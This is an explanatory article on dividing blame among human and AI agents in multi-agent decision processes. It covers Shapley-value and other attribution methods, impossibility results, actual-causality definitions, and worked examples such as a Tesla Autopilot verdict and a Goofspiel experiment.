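# Goran Radanovic on blame attribution and accountability in multi-agent decision making

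## What should a fair division of blame among decision makers satisfy?

Blame attribution in multi-agent decision making means dividing responsibility for a bad result among the decision makers who jointly produced it. They may be people, machines or both. This is difficult because the effect of each one's choice depends on what the others do. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long worked on the problem. The computer scientist Stelios Triantafyllou argued in *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that it is now a practical problem too, because AI systems handle more and more everyday tasks.

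A court in Miami recently had to divide blame between a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour into a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had failed to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and had done too little to keep drivers attentive, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible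 and Tesla 33%. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and in July three state attorneys general asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Jurors can split blame 67 to 33 without a formula, but computing such shares requires a formula and criteria for judging which formulas are fairer.

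Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study how to assign blame in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They take accountability to mean that an actor justifies its decisions and faces consequences for them. Justifying decisions requires explanations, while imposing consequences requires a way of assigning blame, which is the paper's subject. Goran Radanovic leads the multi-agent systems group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Saarbrücken, Germany. Triantafyllou did this work as a doctoral student under Radanovic's guidance, and Adish Singla is a colleague at the institute.

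### The model and the shortfall

In this work, an *agent* is any decision maker in the team, human or machine. An agent's *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each situation. The policies of all the agents together make up the *joint policy*, π.

The agents act inside a *multi-agent Markov decision process*, or MMDP. At every step each agent picks an action, the team receives a single shared reward that depends on the current state and on everybody's actions, and the state then changes with known probabilities. The quality of a joint policy is its expected discounted return,

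J(π) = E[ R(s₁, a₁) + γR(s₂, a₂) + γ²R(s₃, a₃) + … ],

where s and a are the state and the combined action at each step, R is the reward, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The shared reward matters for what the model can represent. A driver and a carmaker have partly opposed interests, whereas the agents in an MMDP all want the same thing and fall short of it through bad or badly coordinated choices.

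Call the joint policy that the agents really follow π^b (b for behaviour), and the best possible one π∗. The team's *inefficiency* is the gap between them:

Δ = J(π∗) − J(π^b).

This is the quantity to be divided. It is an average over everything that might happen under the agents' policies, so it measures how badly a team performs in general, and a single crash is only one of the outcomes it averages. Blame for a particular event needs different tools, which the same three researchers built in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022).

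To divide Δ one has to know what each agent, and each group of agents, could have done about it. That is a *counterfactual* question, a question about what would have happened had some choice been different. Triantafyllou and colleagues answer it with the *marginal inefficiency* of a group S. Let the members of S switch to whatever policies would serve the team best while everyone outside S carries on as before. The resulting gain is

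Δ_S = max J(π_S, π^b_−S) − J(π^b),

where the maximum runs over all policies π_S that the group could adopt and π^b_−S stands for the unchanged policies of the rest. For the whole team Δ_S equals Δ, and for the empty group it is zero.

Blaming each agent i for its own marginal inefficiency Δ_i can assign too much blame in total, or none at all when the team has suffered a loss. A stylised version of the crash shows both problems. Suppose the team loses 1 in a collision that either the driver or the car could have prevented by braking, but neither brakes. Then Δ is 1, but the driver and the car each have a marginal inefficiency of 1, so their scores add up to twice the damage. Now suppose the collision could be prevented only if the driver steered and the car also released its hold on the lane. Neither could have prevented it alone, so both scores are 0 although the team still lost 1.

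Both patterns are possible, since Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that any table of group values can come from some MMDP, provided that the value is zero for the empty group and never falls as a group gains members. This result links the problem to cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group jointly earns or owes. Once Δ_S has been calculated for every group, the states and actions behind those values are no longer needed, and dividing the blame becomes a problem of a kind that economists have studied since the 1950s.

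### Eight properties

A blame attribution method takes an MMDP and the agents' policies and returns a nonnegative score β_i for each agent i. The 2021 paper lists eight properties one might want such a method to have.

*Validity* requires that the scores add up to no more than Δ. Without it, a team's total blame could exceed the damage, as in the case where either party could have braked.

*Efficiency*, in the game-theoretic sense, is stricter and requires the scores to add up to exactly Δ. A jury that assigns 67% of the fault to one party and 33% to another meets this requirement, since no fault is left over. The requirement is there to make the scores explanatory, since a method that always gives everyone zero has every other property on the list but explains nothing.

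*Rationality* extends the limit to every group of agents S, whose members' total blame may not exceed Δ_S, so no group is blamed for more than it could have prevented. When only the combined manoeuvre would have prevented the collision, Δ_i is 0 for both the driver and the car, so rationality rules out blaming either of them. Efficiency requires their scores to sum to 1, so no division can have both properties in this case.

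*Symmetry* means that agents who make the same difference get the same blame. If swapping i for j leaves the marginal inefficiency of every group unchanged, then β_i = β_j. In a mixed team, a person and a machine with identical effects must therefore receive identical scores. Someone who thinks people should answer for their mistakes in a way that machines cannot would have to add that consideration separately.

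*Invariance* requires that an agent who had no influence get a score of zero. Agent i counts as having no influence if no group's marginal inefficiency rises when i is added to it.

*Contribution monotonicity*, which goes back to the economist Peyton Young's work in 1985, compares two situations, possibly with different teams and tasks. If agent i would add at least as much to every group in the first situation as in the second, i's blame in the first must be at least as high. An agent's blame can therefore depend only on what that agent adds, so it doesn't change when fault shifts among the others.

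These six all come from, or closely follow, the existing literature on sharing costs and gains. The remaining two are new.

*Performance monotonicity* requires that an agent's blame not increase when it switches to a policy under which the team does at least as well, with the other agents' policies held fixed. Otherwise, an agent who wanted to avoid blame might have a reason to keep the worse policy. The condition also covers ties, so two policies that serve the team equally well, given what the others do, must bring the agent exactly the same blame.

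An investigator often has only an estimate of how the agents behave, perhaps from a limited record of their past actions. *Blackstone consistency* requires that the blame score an agent receives under such uncertainty never exceed the score the same method would give with full knowledge. The name refers to the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". The property protects agents only from the investigator's lack of information, and does not correct a method that is unfair even with perfect information. Triantafyllou and colleagues also acknowledge that an investigator who resolves every doubt in the agent's favour will assign too little blame overall, and that agents who expect light penalties have less reason to behave well.

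### Why four of the properties cannot hold together

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together, although each property looks reasonable alone. Their proof uses a game small enough to check by hand. Two agents each make one choice, 0, 1 or 2, and the team receives the reward shown here.

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
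|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

The best achievable reward is 2. Throughout the argument agent 2 plays 0, and only agent 1's choice varies.

Suppose first that agent 1 also plays 0. The team gets nothing, so Δ = 2. Agent 1 could have prevented the whole loss alone by playing 2, and so could agent 2. Their positions are the same, so symmetry requires equal blame. Efficiency requires the two scores to add up to 2, so each agent gets 1.

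Now suppose agent 1 plays 1 instead. The team's reward rises to 0.9, and the inefficiency shrinks to 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. The reward is now 0.9 whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 can no longer reduce the inefficiency alone. Agent 2 also adds nothing to what agent 1 can recover, because agent 1 could still recover the full 1.1 alone by moving to 2. Invariance therefore sets agent 2's blame to zero, and efficiency puts the entire 1.1 on agent 1.

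So agent 1 served the team better, but its blame rose from 1 to 1.1, which violates performance monotonicity. Efficiency, symmetry and invariance determine all four scores, so no method that satisfies those three properties can also satisfy performance monotonicity.

Agent 1's blame rises because its improvement also took away agent 2's ability to help. The total blame to be shared fell from 2 to 1.1, but agent 1's share of it went from half to all. Replacing 0.9 with any other reward from 0 up to, but not including, 1 would also raise agent 1's blame. The effect is largest at 0, where agent 1 swaps one useless action for another, the team's result stays the same, and agent 1's blame doubles.

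In the small game, agent 1 could avoid all blame by playing 2, so the perverse incentive affects only an agent that improves part of the way. This should reassure a designer only a little, because real agents, especially humans, mostly do improve part of the way. Triantafyllou and colleagues also report a simulation in which two standard methods fail to give an agent the least blame for its best available policy.

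A method therefore has to give up at least one of these properties. Splitting Δ equally among all the agents would be efficient and symmetric, and it would reward improvement. In the game, both scores would fall from 1 to 0.55. But an equal split violates invariance, since a bystander who could have changed nothing would get as much blame as everyone else. Giving up efficiency leaves part of the damage unassigned, and giving up performance monotonicity means sometimes penalising an agent for doing better. The established methods for dividing blame and the new one in the 2021 paper make different choices about which properties to keep. Triantafyllou and colleagues decline to give a definitive ranking of the properties, and they warn that treating a generic analysis like theirs as a cure-all could harm the agents who get the blame.

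### Results and rules

All eight properties rest on the assumption that an agent should be judged only by the difference its behaviour makes to the team's return. Philosophers call this view *consequentialist*, and some readers will reject it. The rival *deontological* view is that conduct should be judged by whether it follows certain rules or duties, whatever the consequences.

Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge the objection and illustrate it with an example. Two drivers approach an intersection, one heading north and the other east, both below the speed limit. The eastbound driver runs a stop sign, and they collide. They stipulate that the eastbound driver could have done nothing to avoid the accident, while the northbound driver would very probably have avoided it by speeding. If blame is based on results, the northbound driver deserves more of it, although the eastbound driver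 broke the law. The eastbound driver's marginal inefficiency is therefore zero, and if that driver adds nothing to what the northbound driver could achieve alone, invariance requires the eastbound driver's blame score to be zero too.

The two outlooks differ here largely because of the stipulation. At most real intersections, stopping at the sign would have prevented the collision, and the same driver would be to blame under both. Still, the example shows that a method built on Δ counts running a stop sign only through its effects, while most people feel it is blameworthy in itself.

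They reply that rule-based blame has its own defect because it is rigid. In the example, avoiding a crash may well matter more than keeping to the speed limit. They chose the consequentialist view because it gives clear and practical guidance, at least where one can plausibly estimate what would have happened otherwise, and they mean outcome-based blame to complement rule-based blame rather than replace it.

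I would expect many designers to reach for a third answer, which is to write the rules into the reward.

If the team loses a fixed amount whenever someone runs a stop sign, the eastbound driver could have raised the team's return by stopping, and so gets some blame even in the stipulated case. The calculation works, but it leaves the moral question to whoever sets the penalty, because the size of the penalty determines how much breaking the rule counts relative to damaging a car.

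The Florida jury could weigh the two considerations separately. It divided responsibility for the crash 67 to 33, then awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla contested the punitive damages by defending its conduct, saying that it had shown no "reckless disregard for human life", according to Insurance Journal.

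## How should blame be divided when a team performs badly on average?

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare five methods of dividing a team's inefficiency Δ. Four apply or adapt familiar ideas from cooperative game theory, and the fifth, *average participation*, is their own. All five use the marginal inefficiency Δ_S of every group S, so one small example, not taken from their paper, can show how much their results differ.

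Suppose three inspectors all approve a faulty machine, causing their team a loss of 1. Stopping the delivery would have taken at least two refusals, so Δ_S is 0 for each inspector alone and 1 for any pair or all three.

### Looking at agents one at a time

*Marginal contribution* blames each agent for its own marginal inefficiency, β_i = Δ_i. When the driver and the car could each have prevented the crash by braking, this rule assigned twice the damage in total. Here it assigns too little blame, because no inspector could have stopped the delivery alone and so all three get 0. Its advantage is that it gives agents an incentive to perform better. The best an agent could achieve depends only on the others' policies, so when the agent raises the team's return, its blame falls by the same amount. The method therefore satisfies performance monotonicity, which none of the other four methods fully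 does.

*Max-efficient rationality* hands out as much blame as it can without blaming any group for more than that group could have prevented:

maximise β₁ + … + βₙ, subject to Σ_{i in S} β_i ≤ Δ_S for every group S.

Max-efficient rationality resembles the *core* in cooperative game theory, which is the set of divisions that share out the full amount without exceeding any group's limit. Often no such division exists, and max-efficient rationality then assigns less than the full amount. Each inspector's limit is 0, so again nobody gets any blame. In the braking case the total is right, but any split of the loss between driver and car is a solution, including one that puts everything on the driver. Someone has to add a tie-breaking rule, which is why the method does not guarantee symmetry.

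Both methods assign the inspectors no blame because no inspector could have helped by acting differently alone. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) give a larger example of this problem in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. A hundred fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too. Judged individually, every fisherman has a degree of blame close to 0, yet as a group they are clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate how blameworthy each group is, then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members. Two years later, Triantafyllou and colleagues applied the Shapley value to agents who act repeatedly.

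### Averaging over groups

To find an agent's *Shapley value*, imagine that the agents switch to their best behaviour one after another, in random order. The agent's score is the average amount that its own switch adds:

β_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (Δ_{S∪{i}} − Δ_S),

where n is the number of agents and the sum runs over all groups S without i. The factor in square brackets is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. An inspector makes the difference only by coming second, which happens in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 and the scores add up to the loss.

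The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. Peyton Young proved the original version of this result, Friedenberg and Halpern rely on it, and Triantafyllou and colleagues prove it again for MMDPs. Anyone who accepts these three properties must therefore accept the Shapley value, even though it sometimes gives an agent more blame for an improvement. Friedenberg and Halpern also cite work from 2016 in which Ferey and Dehez applied the method to lawsuits where the damage from one party's act depends on what earlier parties did, and found that the results fitted some existing case law.

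The two papers agree on how to apportion blame but differ on what a group could have done. Friedenberg and Halpern reduce a group's blame when coordination would have been costly. If the fishermen had no common language, they would deserve very little blame. In another example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill, and two members who voted no hold the same beliefs about their colleagues. Switching sides would have cost one of them 2,000, and his degree of blame is 0.073. It would have cost the other 500, and his is 0.120. Δ_S includes no such reduction because it assumes that the members of S could simply have adopted their best joint policy, so the inspectors would get the same scores whether they shared an office or had never met.

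The *Banzhaf index* uses the same differences as the Shapley value but weights every group equally:

β_i = Σ (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · (Δ_{S∪{i}} − Δ_S).

An inspector's colleagues can form four groups, counting the empty one. Joining either of the two one-person groups adds 1, and joining the others adds nothing, so each inspector gets 2/4 = 1/2. The three inspectors' blame adds up to 1.5, but the loss is 1. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices for explaining AI systems, attributes this mismatch to the fixed weights, which do not generally make the scores add up to the value of the whole group.

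In place of efficiency, the Banzhaf index has *2-efficiency*, which means that the scores of two players add when the players merge, as *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) explains. This matters when it is unclear whether to count something as one agent or two. If two of the inspectors were one company making a single decision, the company could have stopped the delivery alone. Its Banzhaf score would be 1, the sum of the two inspectors' scores of 1/2. Its Shapley value would also be 1, but the two inspectors' separate Shapley values add up to only 2/3. So under the Shapley value, counting a car's perception and steering software as two agents instead of one may change the manufacturer's total blame.

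*Average participation* looks at how much each group could have recovered, not at what an agent adds to it. An agent is *pivotal* if it adds something to at least one group. The method takes each group's Δ_S, splits it equally among the group's pivotal members, and averages over all groups except the empty one:

β_i = [ 1 / (2ⁿ − 1) ] · Σ Δ_S / p_S,

where the sum runs over the groups that contain i, and p_S is the number of pivotal agents in S. Agents who are not pivotal get 0. Each inspector belongs to two pairs, which contribute 1/2 apiece, and to the group of three, which contributes 1/3. The sum is 4/3, and dividing by the seven possible groups gives 4/21. The inspectors' total is 4/7, so the method leaves 3/7 of the loss unassigned.

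| | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each inspector's blame** | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4/21 |
| **Validity** | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| **Efficiency** | no | no | yes | no | weaker form |
| **Rationality** | yes | no | no | no | no |
| **Symmetry** | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Invariance** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
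| **Contribution monotonicity** | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **Performance monotonicity** | no | yes | no | no | weaker form |

### What average participation gains and loses

No method can satisfy efficiency, performance monotonicity, symmetry and invariance all at once, so Triantafyllou and colleagues weaken the first two. *Average efficiency* requires the total blame to equal the average of Δ_S over all non-empty groups S. The weaker form of performance monotonicity protects an agent that improves from greater blame, but only if the same agents are pivotal before and after the improvement.

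A second uniqueness theorem shows that average participation is the only method that combines average efficiency, symmetry and invariance with two further properties. One relates an agent's blame to the marginal inefficiency of the groups it belongs to. The other requires that, of two pivotal agents, the one whose groups' marginal inefficiency rises more also receives the larger increase in blame. Both apply only while the set of pivotal agents stays the same. The proof starts with a table of group values in which all pivotal agents are interchangeable, then enters the true value of one group at a time. At each step, the properties keep the scores of agents outside that group fixed and require the pivotal agents inside it to share the change equally. The assumptions therefore come very close to requiring equal sharing, so the theorem gives someone who doubts that a group's members should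 share equally little reason to accept it.

In the game from the impossibility proof, the Shapley value raises agent 1's blame from 1 to 1.1 when agent 1 improves the team's reward from 0 to 0.9. The new method, average participation, lowers it from 1 to about 0.73. But the weaker guarantee does not cover this case, because agent 2 stops being pivotal. If the reward rose only to 0.4, average participation would also raise agent 1's blame, to about 1.07. Triantafyllou later wrote that the method was meant to guarantee that "an agent is always incentivized to reduce the system's inefficiency", which is a stronger guarantee than the theorem provides.

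Agent 1's score falls to 0.73 because the average still includes the group consisting only of agent 2, even though agent 2 is now a bystander. That group has a value of 0, which reduces the score to two thirds of 1.1. Adding more bystanders would reduce it further, towards half of 1.1. With the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index, agent 1's blame would stay at 1.1 however many bystanders there were.

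Pivotality also makes scores jump when an agent's influence changes slightly. If a driver could have prevented an entire loss of 1, a passenger could have prevented 0.001 of it, and both together could have prevented no more than the driver alone, the passenger is still pivotal and shares the pair's value equally with the driver. Average participation then gives the passenger about 0.17 and the driver 0.5. If the passenger had no influence, the scores would be 0 and 0.67. The Shapley value gives the passenger 0.0005 in the first case, which seems far more sensible.

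Scaling the scores up until they add to Δ would restore efficiency while keeping symmetry and invariance, so by the impossibility theorem some agent would again be blamed more for improving. One can instead defend leaving part of the loss unassigned on principle. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and not in fixed amounts from each. On that view, some of a group's blame belongs to no individual. But average participation does not identify that part, since it leaves a third of the loss unassigned even when one agent could have prevented all of it and the other could do nothing.

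### Blame when the policies are only estimated

Triantafyllou and colleagues consider three ways to divide blame when the investigator has only a range of plausible policies for each agent, using the Shapley value as their main case.

The same two-agent game can show the differences. The investigator knows that agent 2 played 0 but cannot tell whether agent 1 played 0 or 1. With full knowledge, the Shapley value would assign each agent a blame of 1 if agent 1 played 0. If agent 1 played 1, it would assign 1.1 to agent 1 and 0 to agent 2.

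A *point estimate* treats the investigator's best guess as the truth. If the investigator guesses that agent 1 played 0 when it really played 1, the agents receive a total blame of 2 for a loss of 1.1. The *valid* version avoids this by assuming the plausible joint policy with the highest return. In this example, it assumes agent 1 played 1, and assigns 1.1 to agent 1 and 0 to agent 2. The total blame can never exceed the true loss, but an individual agent can still be blamed too much. If agent 1 really played 0, it gets 1.1 instead of the 1 it would get under full knowledge.

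The *Blackstone-consistent* version calculates each agent's lowest plausible blame separately, so neither agent can receive more than it would under full knowledge. Agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 0. The scores may come from different accounts of what happened, and their total may fall well short of the loss. If agent 1 played 0, half of the loss of 2 goes unassigned, and agent 2 gets no blame even though it could have recovered everything alone.

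Such leniency weakens the incentive to behave well. It can also favor an operator whose machine keeps poor records over one whose machine logs everything, because widening the range of plausible policies can lower an agent's minimum blame but never raise it. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not discuss this side effect. A court or regulator that used the method would need separate rules on record-keeping, or would have to hold missing records against whoever should have kept them.

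### Two simulated teams

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods in two simulations. In the first, two agents control one actor that has to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. The goal gives a reward of 1, while ordinary squares carry a penalty of 0.01, some carry 0.02, and dangerous ones carry 0.5. Agent 1 chooses the moves, and Agent 2 can replace any of them with the best one for a penalty of 0.05.

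Agent 1 chose the best move with probability 0.4 and otherwise followed its own flawed policy. The researchers varied the value that agent 2 assumed for this probability when planning its overrides. When the assumption is correct, agent 2 serves the team as well as it can, so a method that satisfies performance monotonicity must assign agent 2 its lowest blame at that value. Marginal contribution and average participation did so, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, did not.

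The formula suggests why. With two agents, agent 2's Shapley score is the average of its own marginal inefficiency and Δ − Δ₁, the loss that would remain if agent 1 did its best. In that case, every override would waste 0.05. Agent 2 can therefore reduce its blame by trusting agent 1 too much and overriding it too rarely, which is the wrong incentive for a safety monitor.

The second simulation tests coordination. Four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower level of a graph. At each step the team gains 1 if the combined weight on the lower level reaches a threshold, and loses 1 otherwise. All four agents always choose the upper level, so the team always fails. At thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10, at least one, two, three and four agents respectively would have to switch for the team to succeed. The weights and thresholds imply the following totals,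 as multiples of the team's loss.

| Agents needed | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

Marginal contribution breaks validity when any agent could have fixed the problem alone, and the Banzhaf index breaks it only when exactly two agents are needed to fix it. Average participation never breaks validity, but the total blame it assigns shrinks quickly as more agents have to act together. When all four agents must switch, it assigns only a fifteenth of the loss. In a team of ten who all had to act together, it would assign 1/1023 of the loss, which is hardly more informative than assigning no blame.

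Triantafyllou and colleagues tested robustness by giving the methods increasingly inaccurate estimates of the agents' policies, in the grid and in a version of the graph where the team had to divide evenly between the levels. Using point estimates typically led to too much blame, and the excess grew with the errors. Among the Blackstone-consistent versions, average participation stayed closest to the scores it would give under full knowledge, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality dropped to assigning no blame even when the errors were fairly small.

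The good result for average participation partly reflects how the researchers measured robustness. They used the absolute difference between scores, which favors methods that assign little blame, and they point out that giving everyone 0 would be perfectly robust. Still, a similar tension appears in research on how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that the Banzhaf value is the most robust in one broad class of methods, which also includes the Shapley value. The Shapley value is the most robust in a class whose scores must add up to the whole.

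Dividing blame cautiously also takes more computing time. On a personal laptop, the Shapley value for the four-agent graph took about 2 seconds to compute with known policies and about 4 seconds in its valid version. The Blackstone-consistent version took about 92 seconds, because it solves separate optimisation problems for every group. Four agents form only 15 non-empty groups, but each further agent roughly doubles the number. *Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Path Finding Execution Failures* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2023) divides blame among the faults that make robots deviate from their planned routes. Computing exact Shapley values for 13 faults took 36 seconds on average.

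## Which actions caused a particular failure, and how responsible is each agent?

A team's inefficiency is an average, so it doesn't show which decisions led to a particular crash. It can even be zero for a team that crashed despite following the best possible policies. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic address this in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They look for the *actual causes* of a single outcome, meaning the smallest sets of actions that were critical to it, and use them to work out how responsible each agent is.

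### Replaying one course of events

In an MMDP, every agent can base its choices on the full state of the world. The 2022 paper uses a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, in which each agent sees only part of that state. After every step, an agent receives an observation and updates its *information state*, the information it uses to choose its next action, which could be a complete record of the past or only the latest observation. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each information state.

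These probabilities cannot settle what would have happened on one occasion. Suppose braking on a wet road prevents a collision 70% of the time, and a driver who didn't brake has hit someone. The 70% describes wet roads in general, but the investigator wants to know about that road at that moment. The researchers therefore rewrite the Dec-POMDP as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that fixes every variable from its causes and random noise. The state, for example, becomes

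S_t = g(S_{t−1}, A_{t−1}, U_t),

where A is the agents' combined action and U is the noise. Observations, information states and actions get similar equations. The values that all the noise terms took on one occasion make up the *context*, and the context determines the whole course of events.

To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, one replaces the agent's action with the alternative, keeps the context fixed, and solves the equations again. The other agents still follow their policies, so they may react to the change.

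### Two poisonings

Lawyers have long used the *but-for test*, by which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test also applies to a set of actions, as long as no smaller part of the set passes by itself. Its main weakness is that it can miss a cause when another action would have produced the same outcome. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the test.

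In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) solves this by letting the investigator hold other facts as they really were while changing the suspected cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that fact stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't break, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Holding facts fixed can't make Billy's throw matter in the same way. The facts held fixed are the *contingency*. When Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt this definition to Dec-POMDPs, they allow only actions as causes and contingencies. They then use two examples to argue that neither test suits agents who react to each other.

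In one example, an assassin can reach a victim's table twice before dinner, and always poisons the water unless it already contains poison. The assassin poisons it on the first visit, leaves it alone on the second, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would find clean water on the second visit and poison it. Saving the victim therefore requires preventing the poisoning on both visits. By the but-for test, the cause of death includes the assassin's decision *not* to poison the water on the second visit.

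The researchers find this counterintuitive, because the assassin held back only on seeing that the water was already poisoned. In the replay the water is clean, so the decision that has to change is one the assassin never faced. They propose a property called *Counterfactual Eligibility*, which allows an action to be part of a cause only if its agent has the same information state in the replay as in reality. Halpern's definition gives the right answer here, since it can hold the action on the second visit fixed at "no poison" and name the first poisoning as the only cause.

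Halpern's definition fails on their other example. A bodyguard can put an antidote into the victim's water or wine. The antidote works only if it is in the same glass as the poison, so the assassin sees which drink the bodyguard chose and poisons the other. The bodyguard picks the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

Under the but-for test, only the assassin's choice is a cause. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice is also a cause, because with the poison held fixed in the wine, moving the antidote to the wine would have saved the victim. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, since the assassin would have switched drinks. Halpern handles a similar puzzle by excluding replays that are less normal than what actually happened. That doesn't help here, because the victim survives only in replays where the assassin poisons the drink containing the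 antidote, and excluding those as abnormal leaves the death without any cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues respond with a second property, *Actual Cause-Witness Minimality*, which requires that the cause and its contingency together contain no unnecessary actions. The bodyguard's choice needs the assassin's choice as its contingency, but changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim, so the two choices together violate the property.

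Their own definition satisfies both properties and works in three steps:

1. Find a but-for cause, together with alternative actions that would have prevented the outcome.
2. Replay events with those alternatives, and compare each agent's information state with the real one at every action in the set.
3. Put the actions with an unchanged information state into the actual cause, and the rest into the contingency.

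In the dinner-table example, the assassin's first poisoning is the cause and the second visit is the contingency. In the bodyguard example, the only cause is the assassin's choice of the wine. The contingency may also include actions that nobody took, which Halpern's definition excludes.

### From causes to degrees

An actual cause can involve several agents, and one outcome can have many causes. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by how close an action came to being decisive. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1.

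*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) extended this to agents with several tasks. For each cause, let k be the number of actions in the cause and its contingency, and m the number of actions in the cause that are the agent's. The agent's degree of responsibility is the largest m/k over all causes. Suppose one road contractor skips both the preparatory work and the surfacing, and a second, who was due to lay cables in between, would not have turned up anyway. Their degrees are 2/3 and 1/3. If the second contractor would have turned up, the degrees are 1 and 0. Nobody can observe which is true because the preparatory work never happened, so Alechina and colleagues suggest averaging over the possibilities.

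This measure makes the assassin half as responsible as a less determined one who would have tried only once. The first poisoning is the cause and the second visit is the contingency, so m/k is 1/2. The less determined assassin needs no contingency and gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving the agent's own contingency actions out of k, so both assassins get 1. The idea is close to performance monotonicity, since a worse policy should not reduce an agent's responsibility. But the correction covers only the agent's own hypothetical mistakes, so an agent's degree of responsibility can still fall because others would have made mistakes in the replay.

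They also replace the largest ratio with a weighted average over all the *cause-witness pairs*, where a witness consists of the contingency and the alternative actions that would have prevented the outcome:

degree of agent i = Σ b_c · (m_c / k_c) / Σ b_c,

where c runs over the pairs and b_c is the weight of each. This answers a criticism by Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*. In their example, players 1 and 3 could together have changed the result, and so could players 2 and 3. The older measure gives all three players 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups.

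Averaging loses some information. The older measure gives the driver and the car each a degree of 1 if either could have prevented a crash by braking, and 1/2 if both had to act. An equally weighted average gives each 1/2 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether one of them could have prevented the crash alone.

### Testing the definitions on a card game

The researchers compared the definitions on a version of the card game Goofspiel with two teams of two. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, the top card of a shuffled deck becomes the prize, all players reveal a card at once, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. The two agents under study are teammates and follow simple fixed rules. One, here called the matcher, plays the card equal to the prize if possible. The other, here called the high-low player, plays its highest card for valuable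 prizes and its lowest for the rest. Their opponents choose partly at random.

In one five-card game, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, all four players matched every prize, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Even this simple game has 19 cause-witness pairs under the new definition, each a minimal way in which the agents could have won. For example, the matcher could have opened with a 1 or a 2. That would have lost the first prize but saved the 5 for later, and it would have put the opponents ahead, which makes them play lower cards.

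The 19 pairs imply the following degrees of responsibility for the draw.

| How the pairs count | Matcher | High-low player |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest m/k (older measure)** | 1 | 0.50 |
| **Average, one pair per cause** | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| **Average, one pair per cause and set of alternative actions** | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| **Average of all pairs** | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| **Average of all pairs, weighted by gain in score** | 0.29 | 0.66 |

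The high-low player's opening 5 is a cause under eight combinations of alternatives and contingencies, so its share of responsibility grows as the method counts more of them. This reverses the ranking of the two agents, even though the game and the list of causes stay the same. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not identify one set of weights as correct, so anyone using the method would have to justify their choice.

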